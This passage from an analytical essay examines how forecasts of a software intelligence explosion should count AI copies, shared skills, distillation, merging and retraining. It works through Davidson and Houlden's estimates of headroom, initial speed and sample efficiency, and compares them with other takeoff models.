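An extra order of magnitude of headroom moves the limit further away by about a year of progress at recent rates, but doesn't change the initial speed. In the median case, it barely delays the point where progress begins to slow.

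Suppose a forecaster decides that sharing skills between copies is worth a factor of ten. The table shows how the median values change depending on where the forecaster enters that factor.

| Where the factor of ten goes | Initial speed, compared with recent software progress | Distance to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (Davidson and Houlden's medians) | 8 times | 11 OOMs |
| Number of copies | 16 times | 11 OOMs |
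| Headroom | 8 times | 12 OOMs |
| Both | 16 times | 12 OOMs |

The last row counts one saving twice. It describes an explosion that runs at double speed and also goes further, although the forecaster has only one reason for changing anything. Even the second row is justified only if the company can run ten times as many copies as Davidson and Houlden assumed, for example because each takes a tenth of the compute to run. If the factor of ten only reflects that copies don't have to learn separately, the first row is the right one, because ASARA's million human-equivalents already include that saving.

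The error could be much bigger than one OOM. With a million copies, each copy's share of the training compute is 1e22 FLOP instead of 1e28. A forecaster who counted this as six OOMs of learning efficiency would raise the estimated headroom from 6–16 to 12–22 OOMs. That would add six years of progress at recent rates without any change in how well AI learns.

Copies still matter when they are counted as a deployment advantage. In the median case, ten times as many copies would halve the time needed to reach any given level of software, while an extra order of magnitude of headroom would mostly affect what happens near the end. The number of copies may well matter more than headroom for how much progress fits into one year.

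### One lifetime, a million lifetimes or a whole society

The opening comparison changed the result by changing the human baseline. Taking this further makes the effect very large.

| Human baseline | Human computation | ASARA's training run in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 1e24 FLOP | 10,000 times as much |
| A million lifetimes | 1e30 FLOP | a hundredth |
| Eight billion lifetimes | 8e33 FLOP | about 1/800,000 |

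ASARA is the same in every row, so it goes from four OOMs worse than people in the top row to nearly six OOMs better in the bottom one without any discovery about learning. The bottom row also compares different bodies of knowledge. Eight billion people all learn a language and most learn some arithmetic, but between them they also know millions of jobs, places and other people. One trained model doesn't have all of that knowledge, however many copies there are.

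A million lifetimes is a sensible baseline for comparing the cost of a million AI copies with the cost of the million accountants they would replace. It doesn't help estimate headroom. The brain matters to that estimate only because it shows that about 1e24 FLOP and a good education can produce an expert, and a million brains provide no further evidence about how little computation is enough.

A good education also depends on knowledge that other people built up. A child who grew up without language, teachers or books wouldn't become an accountant, however well their brain learned. People invented arithmetic and bookkeeping over many centuries, and each generation improved them and passed them on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the term "collective brain" for a population that builds up knowledge this way. If the true human baseline is a whole society and its past, 1e24 FLOP leaves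 out almost everything that made the accountant possible.

But AI inherits the same knowledge, mostly through text that people wrote. Let K be all the computation that went into producing that knowledge. The total for a million accountants is then K + 1e30 for humans and K + 1e28 for AI. If K were 1e33, an invented figure, the totals would differ by only about 0.1%. Adding K to both sides obscures the difference in learning that the comparison was supposed to measure, so it makes sense to leave K out as long as both learners have the inherited knowledge.

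AI may not always have ready-made teaching material. In Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, Davidson points out that models understand today's AI methods so well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such material will exist, and a few papers by the inventor won't be enough for a model with poor sample efficiency. The company would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, which takes compute. Davidson calls this extra compute a "paradigm tax". The human lifetime then becomes a less reliable guide to what AI could do, because it assumes that the teaching material already exists.

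Culture also weakens the claim that each person has to learn everything from scratch. A student has to learn bookkeeping but doesn't have to reinvent it. Schools and books also share skills, and they do it well enough to have supported every human profession.

### One test for every mechanism

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the mechanism lets a fixed training budget achieve more. The budget has to count every FLOP spent on producing the weights, including the training of any teachers or specialists. Otherwise almost any mechanism looks efficient, because someone else has already done the most compute-intensive part. The answers below apply this test to the evidence on each mechanism.

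| Mechanism | Does it raise what a fixed training budget achieves? | Where to count the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | No | Number of workers |
| Averaging updates during training | No | Shorter training runs |
| Learning from deployed copies | Yes, if it provides useful data the model lacked | Data rows of the headroom list |
| Merging fine-tunes | Slightly at best | Reuse of earlier training |
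| Distilling one model into another | No for a single student | Reuse, and cheaper running |
| Notes and skill files | No, because the weights don't change | Performance of running copies |
| Exchanging internal states | No, but it may improve teams | Coordination |
| Passing skills to the next model | Yes for one run, no for the whole series | Retraining time |

Pooling appears in two rows because it can mean either averaging updates or collecting experience from deployed copies. Averaging updates saves calendar time, but the run uses at least as much computation and experience as before. Collecting experience can make training more efficient, because new records from a thousand workplaces may let a company that has run out of good data train a better model with the same compute. That gain belongs in the headroom list's existing rows for more data and better data.

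But pooling doesn't necessarily improve sample efficiency. Davidson says in the Forethought article that what counts is how much real-world data AI needs to learn a job. If the shared model needs a month of experience from each of a thousand copies, it needs about 83 years of experience in total, even though the copies gather it in a month.

The coordination row is harder to classify. Davidson and Houlden count it as headroom, although exchanging internal states improves a team after training rather than the model that training produces. Their choice is defensible, because a better team gets more out of the same training run and, unlike exact copying, the improvement is still to come. But better coordination would also reduce the duplicated work that gave the figure of 0.6. If it eliminated duplication, the 0.6 would become 1 and the exponent would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, so ten times as many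 copies would speed up research by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2. A forecaster who raised the exponent and kept the coordination row might be counting better coordination twice.

### Merging and distillation

Whether merging passes the test depends on which models the company already has. If it has to train the specialists first, merging takes as much compute as joint training and produces a somewhat different model, with no clear gain in efficiency.

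A company that downloads nine fine-tunes from the internet can merge them at almost no cost because other people paid for the training. The saving is real in the company's own accounts, but an estimate of how far learning itself could improve should also count the compute used for that training, which leaves a saving close to zero.

Distillation from a single teacher fails the test more clearly once the budget includes the teacher's training, but it can produce a small model that takes little compute to run. If a model takes half as much compute to run, the company can run twice as many copies. Davidson and Houlden call this a doubling of software, and the gain should also be counted with the copies.

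Distillation from several specialists might make training more efficient. In Ma and colleagues' Qwen3 test, it gave better results than joint reinforcement learning, but in two of the three subjects, the specialists and the student together needed roughly a sixth more samples. If as many extra samples wouldn't have helped joint training, then splitting up the learning and recombining it produces a better model from the same budget. The gain would be modest, but it would count as training efficiency because the company would get it even if it only ever ran one copy of the student.

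### Skills that carry over to the next model

The hardest case is a new generation that starts with the old one's skills. Its training run is shorter because earlier runs already produced some of those skills. How much this matters depends on how much retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple way to estimate how much retraining delays acceleration. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. For overall AI progress to go twice as fast, training runs must also take half as long. A company can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. It then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20%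 longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two.

Davidson and Houlden added this cost to a variant of their model, and the results hardly changed.

| Result | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 41% |
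| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining slightly raises some of the probabilities even though, in this variant, it makes acceleration more gradual. It also makes the later slowdown more gradual, because the company can let training runs get longer again.

Davidson and Houlden still give five doublings as a rough median, which doesn't fit their other medians. In their formula, the number of doublings needed for research to go twice as fast is 1/(p(1 − 1/r)), where p is the exponent for parallel labour. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, that is 20 doublings. Retraining would raise it by only 5%, to 21. And r falls below 1 long before software has doubled 20 times at that rate of acceleration, so in the median case research never becomes twice as fast.

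Reusing skills can save at most what retraining requires, which in this variant is very little. Suppose distillation halved the compute needed to train each new generation. Training would take half as long from then on, so the company would have one fewer halving to achieve by other means, but doubling the pace again would take as much work as before. At the median starting speed, software doubles about every 11 days, so the saving is a few weeks at most.

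Retraining matters more if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still take months. Forethought also has a spreadsheet model in which the first AI able to automate research has just finished a 100-day training run. In one set of results, AI capability becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If the first run took only 30 days, the delay is shorter and the explosion takes 10 months. (Infinity here stands in for whatever the real limit is.)

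Carrying skills over can't recover most of those extra months, because the spreadsheet is already based on the assumption that nothing is lost. The compute from the first run still counts towards the total, and later training adds to it. Progress is slower because better training algorithms help only through new training, which takes time to become large compared with the original 100 days. Changes that need no long training run, such as better prompts or more efficient ways of running the model, avoid this delay.

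The gain from accumulated training also has a ceiling. On fixed chips, a company that trained its first model in 100 days has time for 3.65 more runs of that size in the following year. If it used all its chips for training and lost nothing between generations, its final model would contain the results of 4.65 times the original compute, or about 0.7 OOMs more. If half the chips were used for research, as in the spreadsheet, the figure would be 2.8 times, or 0.45 OOMs. The last run would look very efficient by itself, but its result would also depend on the compute used in all the earlier runs. Better algorithms could make each FLOP of later training much more effective, but those gains are already counted in the headroom.

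### Copies in other takeoff models

Other forecasts also separate the number of AI workers from the efficiency of training them. One is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), as summarized in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates the share that AI can do. That share, together with the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments, determines how much research gets done. The research improves software efficiency, which is multiplied by training compute to give effective compute. More copies therefore increase the amount of research, while learning more from a training run increases effective compute directly.

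The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives copying a smaller role in its model. The group distinguishes coding from "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coders speed up research at first, but more coding ability helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs usually depend on better research taste, which lets the company learn more from each experiment.

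In a model like this, a million copies of one researcher provide a great deal of coding labour, but they all have the same taste. If they pooled what they had learned from their experiments, and the next version chose better experiments as a result, taste would improve, and this would count as learning. The AI Futures Project doesn't model this learning separately, and assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, finds two limits of current AI especially plausible, continual learning and data efficiency.

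Davidson likewise thinks that when AI first matches human researchers overall, it will be far more numerous, faster and more knowledgeable than they are, but worse at learning from few examples. According to the Forethought article, today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. One commenter on the article suggests that an accelerating explosion may be impossible until AI comes close to human sample efficiency, because researchers need to keep developing their taste as the field moves on. Davidson thinks poor sample efficiency will slow the early stages but won't prevent acceleration, and he would be surprised if data problems of this kind more than doubled the length of the explosion.

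They disagree about whether many copies can make up for inefficient learning, and neither has direct evidence, because nobody has yet run a research organisation of very many slow-learning AIs. A forecaster who had already combined learning efficiency and copying into a single cost per skilled worker couldn't express that disagreement.
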